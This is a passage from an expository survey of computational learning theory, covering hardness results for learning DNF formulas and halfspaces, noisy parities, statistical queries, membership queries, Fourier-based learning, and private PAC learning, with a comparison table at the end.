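The fastest known learner for DNF formulas takes time 2^Õ(n^(1/3)·log s), but the theorem rules out only polynomial-time learners. Vadhan points out that even the strongest plausible assumption about the number of clauses would not close this gap. The formulas in the reduction have more than 2^K terms, so K is less than log₂ s for a formula of size s. Refutation may become easy with n^O(K) clauses, which is at most n^O(log s), so the reduction cannot rule out a learner that uses quasi-polynomially many examples.

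Vadhan also found a possible way around this limit. By his equivalence, learning DNF formulas amounts to refuting a system of equations with random right-hand sides. Each left-hand side gives the value of an unknown formula on a known instance. He showed that we can reverse the roles of formula and instance. Take a formula without negations and let z_ij be 1 if term i contains variable j. On a fixed instance, term i is true if it contains none of the variables that are 0 there. The formula's value is thus

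OR over i of (AND of ¬z_ij over all j with x_j = 0),

which is itself a DNF formula in the bits z_ij. Formulas with negations reduce to this case by adding a variable for each negated one. DNF formulas are therefore efficiently learnable exactly when some efficient algorithm refutes systems of DNF equations with random right-hand sides. If that task takes exponential time even with exponentially many equations, so does learning. Nobody has yet derived this from a better-studied assumption.

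The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect the DNF theorem, which assumes only that no polynomial-time algorithm refutes random formulas. Computational Complexity reports that OpenAI's algorithm works for K-SAT with any fixed K, so it also refutes random formulas, but its running time is far from polynomial.

Assumptions that a problem takes exponential time are more vulnerable to faster algorithms. A new algorithm disproves the claim that, for fixed K, refuting random K-SAT takes time 2^(cn) for some c > 0. Vadhan had suggested a similar assumption, with K growing as a power of n, to show that learning DNF formulas from polynomially many examples takes exponential time. The new algorithm is for fixed K, so it does not settle Vadhan's version, but it makes that assumption less convincing.

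### Any growing number of terms, and small neural networks

Daniely and Vardi's *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) strengthens the theorem to cover DNF formulas with any number of terms that grows with n, however slowly. Its assumption is slightly different and concerns local pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random string into a longer one that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from random bits. The generator is local if each output bit depends on only a constant number k of input bits. In 2000, Goldreich proposed candidates that choose k input positions for each output bit and apply the same function to the bits in those positions.

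The unknown rule is the generator's secret input. Each instance is a group of k positions in that input, and its label is the corresponding output bit. These labels already look random, so the proof does not need to bundle clauses, the step that required log n terms. Any function of k bits is an OR of at most 2^k ANDs. For a given output length, k is constant, but it may have to increase when that length is a higher power of n, so the number of terms must grow at least slowly.

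The elimination algorithm learns k-term DNF formulas in polynomial time for every fixed k. If the assumption holds, no polynomial-time algorithm learns DNF formulas whose number of terms grows with the number of variables, however slowly.

The same paper proves hardness for ANDs of any growing number of halfspaces and for neural networks with one hidden layer and any growing number of hidden units. A small network can represent an AND of halfspaces with one ReLU per halfspace. Each ReLU outputs 0 if the instance satisfies its halfspace and a positive number otherwise, so the sum of the outputs is 0 exactly when the AND is true.

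For a constant number k of halfspaces or hidden units, the paper gives a lower bound of order n^(βk) on the running time, where β is a fixed positive constant. The exponent must therefore grow at least in proportion to k. But β may be small, so the bound does not rule out a fast learner for two halfspaces.

Using the random K-SAT assumption, *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) shows that most networks with one hidden layer stay hard to learn when their weights come from natural distributions such as the normal distribution, so the hardness is not limited to networks with unusual weights. This does not show that such networks are hard to train on ordinary data, because the distribution of instances can still be chosen to make learning difficult.

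### Why NP-hardness has not been enough

Each of these proofs assumes that some problem is hard on average, or at least that a particular problem like the shortest vector problem is hard. A proof from P ≠ NP alone would be more convincing. The usual route would be to turn a SAT formula into a sample so that a learner's success reveals whether the formula is satisfiable. But when the formula is unsatisfiable, no fast program can be allowed to predict the sample's labels well, including programs outside the class.

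Daniely and colleagues report that Applebaum, Barak and David Xiao showed in 2008 that many standard kinds of reduction from NP-hard problems cannot prove that learning is hard unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a sequence of ever larger complexity classes built on NP, and most complexity theorists believe that its levels are all different. The theorem leaves room for unusual reductions, so hardness of learning could still follow from P ≠ NP.

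Learning is also connected to zero-knowledge arguments, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If such arguments exist for a problem that no efficient algorithm can solve, then polynomial-size circuits have no efficient learner. *On basing ZK ≠ BPP on the hardness of PAC learning* proves that relativizing techniques cannot establish the converse. A proof technique relativizes if it stays valid when all algorithms gain access to the same extra subroutine.

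A similar barrier applied to a problem between proper and improper learning, in which the learner may output any efficient program that is nearly as short as possible. Around 1990 Ker-I Ko showed that no relativizing argument could prove this problem NP-hard. Shuichi Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved it NP-hard under randomized reductions, using an argument that does not relativize.

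Hirahara's theorem is stronger than the results for DNF formulas or decision trees because it allows output of any form, though it limits the output's length. It therefore does not rule out an improper PAC learner, which may output a program polynomially longer than the shortest one. Hirahara observed that extending the theorem to allow even modestly longer programs would show that if NP problems are hard in the worst case, some are also hard on average.

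### Learning and the difficulty of measuring complexity

Hirahara also proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any circuit of a given size fits a truth table with some entries left blank. The filled entries act as labelled examples, so the problem is to decide whether a small circuit is consistent with them. This is part of meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to determine the complexity of a given object. Another problem in this field is to decide whether a short program can print a given string within a time limit.

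*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys the links between these problems and learning. An algorithm for such a problem only has to answer yes or no, while a learner must produce a rule. But in many cases, an algorithm that separates structured objects from random ones is enough to construct a learner. Vadhan's conversion of refutation into learning works on the same principle. The survey also covers settings where efficient learning is possible exactly when a particular meta-complexity problem is easy.

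A sufficiently good learner for a class of circuits would imply that some functions have no small circuits in that class, and proving this is a central goal of complexity theory. Finding such a learner could therefore be difficult even where one exists. Most results of this kind concern unrestricted polynomial-size circuits, which are hard to learn if standard cryptography is secure. They show how open questions depend on one another, but they do not derive the hardness of improper learning from P ≠ NP.

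Li, Ren and Zhong (2026), in *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator*, apply a random K-SAT assumption to the related task of labeling a given list of instances so that no small DNF formula fits the labels. If the list is long enough, random labels almost always work, but nobody knows an efficient method that is certain to succeed. They show that under their assumption, even a nondeterministic polynomial-time algorithm, which may guess a solution and then check it, cannot find such labels for every list. The assumption is stronger than the one for learning DNF formulas, because it requires random K-SAT formulas to remain hard to refute even for randomized algorithms that receive help from an untrusted prover.

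## How noise, queries or a known distribution change the answer

The PAC definition may make learning look harder than it is in practice, because the learner must succeed under every distribution of instances, including those that make the labels look like the output of a cipher. It also assumes that every label is correct, which may make learning look too easy. Changing one part of the definition at a time shows how much each part matters.

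### Learning from averages

In the simplest noise model, from Angluin and Laird's 1988 paper, each label flips independently with probability η < 1/2. The learner must still predict the true labels. Such noise can make the elimination algorithm for AND-rules fail, because a single negative example mislabeled as positive can delete a literal that belongs to the target.

Michael Kearns found a general remedy for noisy labels in 1993. In his statistical-query model, the learner never sees individual examples. In each query, it chooses a function of an instance and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives a number within a tolerance τ of the function's average. For an efficient learner, the number of queries and 1/τ must both be polynomial.

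To learn an AND-rule this way, we ask how often each literal is false while the label is yes. The answer is zero, up to the tolerance, for every literal in the target. We delete each literal whose answer is clearly above zero, say more than ε/(2n). Each remaining literal causes the rule to wrongly reject at most ε/(2n) of the instances, and at most 2n literals remain, so the total error is at most ε.

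Noisy examples are good enough to answer such queries. Suppose η = 0.1, and a literal is false on half of all instances, none of them truly positive. A tenth of those instances get a false "yes", so the measured frequency is 0.05. In general,

measured frequency = (1 − 2η)·(true frequency) + η·Pr[literal is false].

The last probability doesn't involve labels, so we can estimate it and solve for the true frequency. The same correction works for any statistical query but requires roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples. Every efficient statistical-query learner therefore tolerates random label noise.

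Linear programming does not tolerate random label noise, because a few wrong labels can leave no halfspace that fits. But in 1996 Avrim Blum, Alan Frieze, Ravi Kannan and Santosh Vempala gave a polynomial-time statistical-query learner for halfspaces, which does tolerate it. With feature expansion, this learner covers all the polynomial threshold functions of the earlier sections, so the running time for DNF formulas still has the form 2^Õ(n^(1/3)) under random noise.

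### Why parities need exponentially many queries

Gaussian elimination learns parities efficiently from noise-free labels by combining individual examples. Statistical-query learners get only estimates of averages over examples, and no such learner can learn parities efficiently. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption.

Foroughmand-Araabi, Goliaei and Golla (2026), in *Non-Evolvability of Monotone DNF under the Uniform Distribution*, use the fact that, with labels written as +1 and −1, any query splits into a part that doesn't depend on the label and a part that measures the label's correlation with some function g(x). When the distribution is known, the learner can get information about the target only from the second part.

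Now let the instances be uniformly random bit strings. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of them, so their correlation is zero. Parities therefore behave like perpendicular unit vectors, and the squares of g's correlations with all 2^n of them add up to at most 1. This means at most 1/τ² parities have a correlation with g above τ. If every answer is 0, each query rules out at most 1/τ² targets. With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, a learner that makes 10^20 queries rules out at most 10^26 of the roughly 10^30 parities, so almost all of them remain possible targets.

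### Parities with noise

The lower bound doesn't rule out methods that look at individual examples. In 2003, Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found one that learns noisy parities in time 2^O(n/log n), using about as many examples. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) describes how it works.

If several instances XOR to the string 100…0, then the XOR of their true labels is 1 exactly when x₁ is in the target parity's subset. With noisy labels, each extra example makes this result less reliable. At noise rate η = 0.1, a single label has correlation 0.8 with the truth, and the XOR of t labels has correlation 0.8^t. When n = 100, Gaussian elimination may combine about 100 examples, which leaves a correlation of about 2·10^−10, so a noise-tolerant algorithm needs to combine far fewer.

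For n = 100, we could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the 100 positions into four blocks of 25. Sort the instances into 2^25 buckets, about 34 million, by their last block.
2. In each bucket, pick one instance and XOR it, along with its label, into all the others. Their last blocks become zero. Discard the one we picked.
3. Do the same for the next two blocks. Every surviving string is now the XOR of eight original instances and is zero outside the first block.
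4. Look for a survivor equal to 100…0 and record its label.

A batch of 270 million random examples almost always contains such a combination. Its recorded label is right with probability (1 + 0.8^8)/2 = 0.584, so a majority vote over 1,000 separate batches is almost certainly right. The same batches can be reused for the other variables. This takes 2.7·10^11 examples in total, while trying every parity would take 10^30 attempts.

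Using more blocks reduces the number of buckets but makes each combination longer, and the number of votes needed grows exponentially with that length. The best balance is about ½·log₂ n blocks, which gives combinations of √n examples and a running time of 2^O(n/log n).

Vadim Lyubashevsky showed in 2005 that n^(1+γ) examples are enough, for any small constant γ > 0, if the algorithm may take time 2^O(n/log log n). His algorithm makes extra examples by XORing small random groups of the original ones. Kothari and colleagues reported in September 2026 that nobody had improved on either result in more than 20 years. They also proved that sum-of-squares methods fail on a related refutation problem that a bucketing algorithm solves in time 2^O(n/log n). Such a failure would therefore be weak evidence that noisy parities are hard to learn, though it is part of the usual evidence that random K-SAT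 is hard to refute.

The best running time depends on the noise rate η. If η is about (ln n)/n, then n random examples are all correct with probability about 1/n, so we can run Gaussian elimination on fresh samples until one gives a rule that passes a test. For n = 100, this means a noise rate of 4.6% and about 110 attempts. Li and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for a noise rate of (log n)²/n.

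Blum, Kalai and Wasserman also used their method to show that a class can be efficiently learnable from noisy examples but not from statistical queries. Their example is the class of parities that depend only on the first log n·log log n variables. Their algorithm learns these from noisy examples in polynomial time, while the counting argument above shows that statistical-query learners need more than polynomially many queries. Very few other classes with this property are known.

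As far as anyone knows, adversarial noise makes parities no harder to learn than random noise does. When inputs are uniform, known reductions turn adversarial label noise into random noise, and the 2003 algorithm then applies (*Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth*, 2026). Kalai, Yishay Mansour and Elad Verbin obtained the same running time in 2008 for agnostic learning of parities under any distribution.

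### When no rule in the class is perfect

Agnostic learning is much harder than learning with random noise, even for AND-rules. Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie showed in 1994 that an efficient agnostic learner for AND-rules would give an efficient learner for DNF formulas. Suppose the target is an s-term DNF formula and half of the instances are positive. Some term accepts at least 1/s of the positive instances and no negative ones, so as a rule it has error at most 1/2 − 1/(2s). An agnostic learner with ε = 1/(4s) then achieves error at most 1/2 − 1/(4s). This makes it a weak learner for DNF formulas, and boosting converts it into a strong one. So if DNF formulas are hard to learn, agnostic learning is hard for AND-rules and for every class that contains them. *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions* (Chen, Patel and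 Servedio, 2026) gives the fastest known algorithm for agnostically learning AND-rules, which takes time 2^Õ(n^(1/3)) for constant ε.

Halfspaces are harder still, because an efficient proper learner may do barely better than random guessing even when the best halfspace is nearly perfect. Daniely cites a theorem by Vitaly Feldman, Parikshit Gopalan, Subhash Khot and Ashok Ponnuswami that no efficient algorithm can distinguish samples on which some halfspace has error at most 2^(−√log n) from samples on which every halfspace has error at least 1/2 − 2^(−√log n). At n = 65,536, these errors would be about 6% and 44%. The theorem assumes that NP-hard problems have no quasi-polynomial-time algorithms, which has not been disproved.

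Daniely's own theorem covers improper learners. It assumes that random K-XOR formulas, in which each constraint requires the XOR of K literals to be 1, are hard to tell from nearly satisfiable ones. Gaussian elimination recognizes satisfiable formulas, but if even a small constant fraction of constraints may fail, the best known algorithms need about n^(K/2) constraints. Daniely assumes only that the problem stays hard with n^(c·√K·log K) constraints, for some constant c > 0. Under this assumption, for every η > 0 and d > 0, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee error below 1/2 − 1/n^d, even if the instances are bit strings and some halfspace has error at most η.

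To turn a formula into examples, we toss a coin for each constraint. On heads we keep it and label it yes, and on tails we negate one of its literals and label it no. If the formula is random, the labels are pure coin tosses. If some assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints, the XOR of a constraint's literals under that assignment nearly always gives the label. A halfspace can't compute an XOR, but it doesn't have to be right every time. A typical constraint has K/2 true literals, give or take roughly √K, and a polynomial of degree about √K·log K can have the right sign throughout that range. By feature expansion, a halfspace in about n^(√K·log K) variables then predicts most labels. This is why the assumption has √K in the exponent where the known algorithms have K/2.

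An unconditional version holds for statistical-query learners, which cannot do noticeably better than chance on halfspaces even when the best halfspace has error close to zero. This is consistent with the 1996 algorithm for random noise, because that noise is spread evenly over all instances, whereas an agnostic learner may face wrong labels concentrated where they mislead it most.

### Hidden directions in Gaussian data

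Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, replaced the average-case assumption with the worst-case assumption that no subexponential-time algorithm can approximate short lattice vectors within polynomial factors on every lattice. Under this assumption, no efficient agnostic learner for halfspaces can beat chance by an inverse polynomial margin, even if the best halfspace's error tends to zero.

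His instances look like draws from a normal distribution in every direction except a secret one. Along that direction, they lie in thin, evenly spaced slabs, with the positive slabs halfway between the negative ones. To a learner that doesn't know the direction, positive and negative instances both look like ordinary Gaussian data, so the labels seem random. Knowing the direction makes it possible to separate the central slabs with a polynomial that changes sign between neighbouring slabs, and feature expansion turns this polynomial into a halfspace. The outer slabs contain so few instances that misclassifying them adds little error.

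Tiegel's assumption is about lattices in general, so Anthropic's quantum attack on structured lattices does not undermine it. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three papers released with the attack support the security of lattice-based encryption.

Knowing the distribution helps, but only to a limited extent. If the instances are Gaussian, an algorithm by Adam Kalai and colleagues fits a low-degree polynomial to get within ε of the best halfspace's error in time n^O(1/ε²), which is polynomial for any fixed ε. Tiegel proved that, under his lattice assumption, the exponent must grow almost as fast as 1/ε².

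The newest bound applies even to halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, whereas earlier proofs needed a boundary that could move away from it. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, base the bound on learning with errors, a relative of noisy parity in which sums are taken modulo a large number q, with small random errors added. If this problem in n dimensions takes more than 2^(n^(1−c)) steps for every constant c > 0, as they assume, then no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error within 1/(log n)^(1/2+c) of the best, for any c > 0. The labels in their proof depend on where a noisy sum falls modulo q, so they alternate like a square wave along the secret direction. A halfspace facing that direction has a small but measurable correlation with the wave.

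A weaker goal is still achievable for Gaussian instances, where known polynomial-time algorithms find a halfspace whose error is at most a constant times that of the best halfspace. If that constant were five and the best halfspace had error 1%, the guarantee would be 5%, which may be good enough. If the best had error 15%, the guarantee would be 75%, which is useless because random guessing achieves 50%.

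### Asking for labels

So far the learner has had to take whatever instances it gets. If it can also choose an instance and request its label, as with Valiant's ORACLE, the requests are now called membership queries. They are most useful for finding relevant variables.

Suppose 00000000 has label no and 11111111 has label yes. We query a string halfway between them, and repeat on whichever half still has different labels at its ends:

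- 11110000: yes, so the label changes somewhere in the first four positions
- 11000000: no, so it changes in position 3 or 4
- 11100000: yes, so it changes in position 3

The strings 11000000 and 11100000 differ only in x₃ and have different labels, so the target depends on x₃. For n variables this binary search takes at most about log₂ n queries.

Membership queries make k-juntas easy to learn under any distribution. The learner keeps a list of the relevant variables it has found and looks for two examples that agree on all of them but have different labels. It then uses queries to run a binary search over the positions where the two examples differ, which finds a new relevant variable. Once no such pair remains, a table over the listed variables fits the sample. For n = 100 and k = 5, this takes at most 35 queries and about 900 examples at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, whereas the learner without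 queries has 75 million sets of variables to try. The total time is polynomial in n and 2^k, so k can be as large as log n.

Monotone DNF formulas also become learnable in polynomial time with membership queries. Take the target (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) and the positive example 1101. The learner switches each 1 to 0 in turn, queries the label of the result, and keeps the change if the label is still positive. Switching off x₁ or x₂ makes the label negative, so both stay on, but x₄ can be switched off. This leaves 1100, which gives the term x₁ AND x₂. The learner adds this term to its hypothesis and repeats the process with the next positive example that the hypothesis labels negative. Each such example yields a new term of the target, so a target with s terms over n variables takes at most sn queries.

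Without queries, monotone DNF formulas are as hard to learn as general DNF formulas, since a new variable can stand for each negated one. That argument fails when the learner can make queries, because the learner could ask about instances in which a variable and the one standing for its negation are both 1.

Nader Bshouty extended the method to decision trees in the 1990s. A tree with s leaves can be written both as a DNF formula with at most s terms and as a CNF formula with at most s clauses, one for each no leaf. His learner describes the target as an AND of several "shifted" monotone DNF formulas. Each has a reference string a and becomes monotone once we swap 0 and 1 in the positions where a has a 1.

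1. If the current hypothesis wrongly accepts a negative instance, that instance becomes a new reference string. It violates some clause of the target that no earlier reference string violated, so this happens at most s times.
2. If the hypothesis wrongly rejects a positive instance, some shifted formula rejects it. Starting from that instance, the learner changes bits to match the formula's reference string for as long as the label stays yes. The positions that still differ give a new term. Each shifted formula needs at most s terms.

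The hypothesis is exactly right after at most s + s² corrections. A PAC learner can stop earlier, once the hypothesis does well on fresh random examples. The algorithm avoids the NP-hardness of finding the smallest decision tree because its hypothesis is not a decision tree.

One of Kearns and Valiant's cryptographic results shows that finite automata are hard to learn from random examples. With queries, they can be learned in polynomial time, as Dana Angluin showed in 1987. Two beginnings of a string lead to different states exactly when some ending gives them different labels, and the learner can test an ending by querying it after each beginning. For parities, queries overcome random noise. If we query a random string and the same string with one bit flipped, the true labels differ exactly when that bit is in the parity's subset. At 10% noise, the comparison is right 82% of the time if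 each answer has fresh noise, and taking the majority over many random strings makes an error very unlikely.

General DNF formulas seem to stay hard even with queries. Angluin and Kharitonov proved that, if one-way functions strong enough to resist polynomial-size circuits exist, DNF formulas are efficiently learnable with queries under arbitrary distributions only if they are efficiently learnable without queries. Their proof attaches a digital signature to each natural instance and labels anything without a valid signature negative. The learner can't forge signatures, so it learns nothing from querying instances it makes up. Formulas with k terms, however, are learnable in time polynomial in n and 2^k, and *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) gives new quasi-polynomial-time algorithms that use queries to learn special cases under arbitrary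 distributions.

In practice, queries need someone who can answer them. When Eric Baum and Kenneth Lang asked people to label handwritten characters generated by their algorithm in 1992, the people could not make sense of many of the images.

### Uniform inputs and the low-degree method

If every n-bit string is equally likely, a term with 20 literals is true on about one instance in a million. A learner for an s-term DNF formula can therefore ignore terms much longer than log₂(s/ε), where ε is the allowed error. Karsten Verbeurgt used this in 1990 to learn DNF formulas in time n^O(log(s/ε)), which is n^O(log n) when s and 1/ε are polynomial in n.

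A more general method uses Fourier analysis. Write bits and labels as +1 and −1. Every function f is then a weighted sum of parities, where the parity χ_S is the product of the variables in a set S:

f(x) = Σ c_S·χ_S(x), with c_S = the average of f(x)·χ_S(x).

For instance, the majority of three variables is ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃. The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1. Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan proposed the low-degree method in 1989:

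1. For each set S of at most d variables, estimate c_S by averaging label × χ_S(x) over the sample.
2. Add up the estimated terms to get a polynomial g.
3. Output the sign of g.

Where this output is wrong, g differs from f by at least 1, so the error is at most the average of (f − g)². That average is the total squared weight on sets larger than d, plus a small amount for inaccurate estimates. In the majority example, d = 1 misses a quarter of the weight, but the sign of ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ is still right on every input.

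The method takes time n^O(d), so it is fast when nearly all the weight is on small sets. For polynomial-size DNF formulas, d of order log n is enough when ε is constant. For circuits of ANDs and ORs with any fixed number of layers, a power of log n is enough, so the method learns these circuits in quasi-polynomial time, although they are hard to learn under arbitrary distributions.

The method makes only statistical queries, and no other algorithm limited to such queries can do much better. An XOR of log₂ s variables has a DNF formula with at most s terms. On 1,024 variables there are about 3·10^23 XORs of ten variables, and every two of them are uncorrelated, so the counting argument for parities applies again.

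This obstacle doesn't arise for monotone functions, because each variable that matters has a nonzero coefficient of its own. Whether monotone DNF formulas are efficiently learnable by statistical queries therefore stayed open until November 2026, when Foroughmand-Araabi and colleagues proved that they are not. No statistical-query learner can reach 1% error with both the number of queries and 1/τ polynomial in n and s. A version of the theorem has a machine-checked proof in Lean.

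The hard targets are ORs of many rarely true monotone gates, each on its own block of variables, with the variables shuffled at random. If each gate were a plain AND, its variables would be slightly dependent when it was false, and a learner could use queries to find out which variables belong together. The new gates are built so that, when a gate is false, the variables in any small group from its block are almost independent of one another. For nearly every target, the average answer over all shuffles is then within the tolerance of the true answer, and a learner that gets only these averages has an error of at least about 23% on average.

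The theorem also applies to Valiant's 2009 model of evolution, which treats evolution as learning in which random mutations survive according to their measured performance. Feldman showed that this process can achieve only what correlation queries can, so monotone DNF formulas are not evolvable under uniform inputs. The theorem's bound does not apply to learners that use ordinary labelled examples, and a polynomial-time one may still exist. The best known upper bound for s terms is about n·(s·log s)^O(log s) at constant ε.

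With both uniform inputs and queries, all DNF formulas are learnable in polynomial time. Jeffrey Jackson proved this in 1994 with the Harmonic Sieve algorithm. Suppose the target has s terms and a fraction p of the instances is positive under some distribution. Then at least one term is true with probability p/s or more, and it is never true on a negative instance. A term is an average of parities, up to signs, so at least one of those parities has correlation p/s or more with the target. That parity is a weak hypothesis, which the algorithm must find among the 2^n parities on n variables.

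Jackson's search builds on work by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin, and by Eyal Kushilevitz and Mansour. It groups parities by which of the first j variables they contain, and estimates each group's total squared weight by querying pairs of instances that share their last n − j bits. Random examples would almost never supply such pairs. The search drops groups whose total is below a threshold θ², which leaves at most 1/θ² groups, and splits those on the next variable. After n rounds, only the heavy parities remain. Boosting changes the distribution, so Jackson used a booster that keeps it close to uniform.

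### Why functions of few variables resist

The low-degree method can learn k-juntas because all their Fourier weight is on sets of at most k variables. If the junta is an XOR of k variables, though, its only nonzero coefficient is on the set of all k. The coefficients of smaller sets then give no clue to which variables matter, so the method must search through all sets of size k, which takes time n^O(k).

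Gaussian elimination finds the XOR easily but does poorly on functions, such as a large AND, that need a high-degree polynomial modulo 2. Elchanan Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Servedio showed in 2003 that no junta is hard for both methods. If all coefficients on sets of size 1 to d are zero, the function is a polynomial modulo 2 of degree at most k − d. Using whichever method suits the target gives a running time of about n^(0.7k).

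Gregory Valiant later improved this to about n^(ωk/4), where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that ω is at most 9/4, which lowers the exponent to about 0.56k, still proportional to k. With noisy labels, even XORs of k variables have this problem, and *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that no algorithm for them runs in time n^o(k).

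Juntas on log₂ n variables have small decision trees and small DNF formulas, so a polynomial-time algorithm for learning either class from random examples would also learn these juntas. No polynomial-time algorithm for learning them from random examples is known, even when the inputs are uniformly distributed.

### Learning without revealing the examples

A learner trained on private mail should not reveal what any one message contained. Differential privacy makes this precise by limiting how much one example can affect the output. If samples S and S′ differ in a single example, then for every set E of possible outputs,

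Pr[output on S is in E] ≤ e^a·Pr[output on S′ is in E] + b,

where a and b are small privacy parameters.

Any statistical-query learner becomes differentially private if a little random noise is added to the answers to its queries. Shiva Kasiviswanathan and colleagues showed in 2008 that parities also have an efficient private learner, although no statistical-query learner can learn them efficiently.

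Thresholds on the real line, which label x yes when x ≥ t, cannot be learned privately from any number of examples when b is suitably small. They have VC dimension 1, and without privacy 90 examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 if the learner puts its cut-off at the smallest positive example. That learner is not private, because its cut-off is someone's exact data point.

The Littlestone dimension explains the difference. It is defined by a game in which an adversary repeatedly names an instance, the learner guesses its label, and the adversary declares the guess wrong. The adversary can do this only as long as some rule in the class fits all the labels so far. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the adversary can force against the best learner. For thresholds on N points, the adversary can force about log₂ N mistakes by naming the middle of the remaining range each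 time. For thresholds on the real line, the remaining range can always be split again, so the adversary can force mistakes without limit.

Noga Alon and colleagues proved that a class is privately learnable exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. Every finite class has finite Littlestone dimension, so for rules on n bits the remaining question is how efficiently they can be learned privately. The proof that infinite dimension rules out private learning uses thresholds, because a class of Littlestone dimension D contains a copy of the thresholds on about log D points. For thresholds on N points, the proof finds samples that differ only in the position of one point x, such that an accurate learner must be slightly more likely to answer yes just above x than just below it. A binary search over the learner's predictions can then locate x, which would violate privacy if x has too many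 possible positions.

This argument shows that private learning of thresholds needs on the order of log* N examples, where log* N is the number of times we must take the base-2 logarithm to bring N below two. For N = 2^65536, log* N is only 5, but it grows without limit as N grows, so thresholds over an infinite domain cannot be learned privately.

In general, privately learning a class of VC dimension v and Littlestone dimension D takes between order v + log* D and order D·log D examples, at fixed accuracy and privacy. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (Dharangutte and Sanyal, October 2026) shows that no formula in v and D can close this gap. It constructs pairs of classes with the same v and D, one of which needs about v + log* D examples and the other about v·log*(D/v).

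What matters is how many separate hard problems fit inside a class. A box in d dimensions contains an independent threshold problem along each axis, and privacy prevents the learner from getting by with too few examples on any of them. The costs therefore add up:

| Class on a grid with N points per axis | Earlier lower bound | New lower bound | Upper bound, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|---|
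| Boxes in d dimensions | d + log* N | d·log* N | d·log* N |
| Unions of k intervals | k + log* N | k·log*(N/k) | k·log* N |
| Halfspaces in d dimensions | d + log* N | d·log* N | d^2.5·log* N |
| Convex polygons with k sides | k + log* N | k·log*(√N/k) | k·log N |

For boxes with d = 100 and log* N = 5, the bound rises from 105 to 500, ignoring constants. All these bounds hold for improper learners. For small ε and a, the number of examples is also multiplied by 1/(εa). The gaps for halfspaces and polygons remain open.

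### Class against setting

In the table, "poly" means polynomial time, and "hard" means that no polynomial-time learner exists under the assumptions described above. Times for DNF formulas assume polynomially many terms, and times for uniformly distributed inputs assume constant ε. Labels are correct except in the agnostic and noise columns.

| Class | Random examples, any distribution | Random label noise | Agnostic | With queries | Uniform inputs, no queries | Private |
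|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND-rules | poly | poly | hard if DNF is | poly | poly | poly |
| Parities | poly | 2^O(n/log n) | 2^O(n/log n) | poly | poly | poly |
| Halfspaces on n bits | poly | poly | hard, even to beat chance | poly | poly | poly |
| Thresholds on the real line | poly | poly | poly | poly | poly | impossible |
| Decision trees with s leaves | n^O(log s) | n^O(log s) | hard if DNF is | poly | n^O(log s) | n^O(log s) |
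| Monotone DNF | 2^Õ(n^(1/3)) | 2^Õ(n^(1/3)) | hard if DNF is | poly | n^O(log n) | 2^Õ(n^(1/3)) |
| DNF | 2^Õ(n^(1/3)) | 2^Õ(n^(1/3)) | hard | hard (poly if inputs are uniform) | n^O(log n) | 2^Õ(n^(1/3)) |
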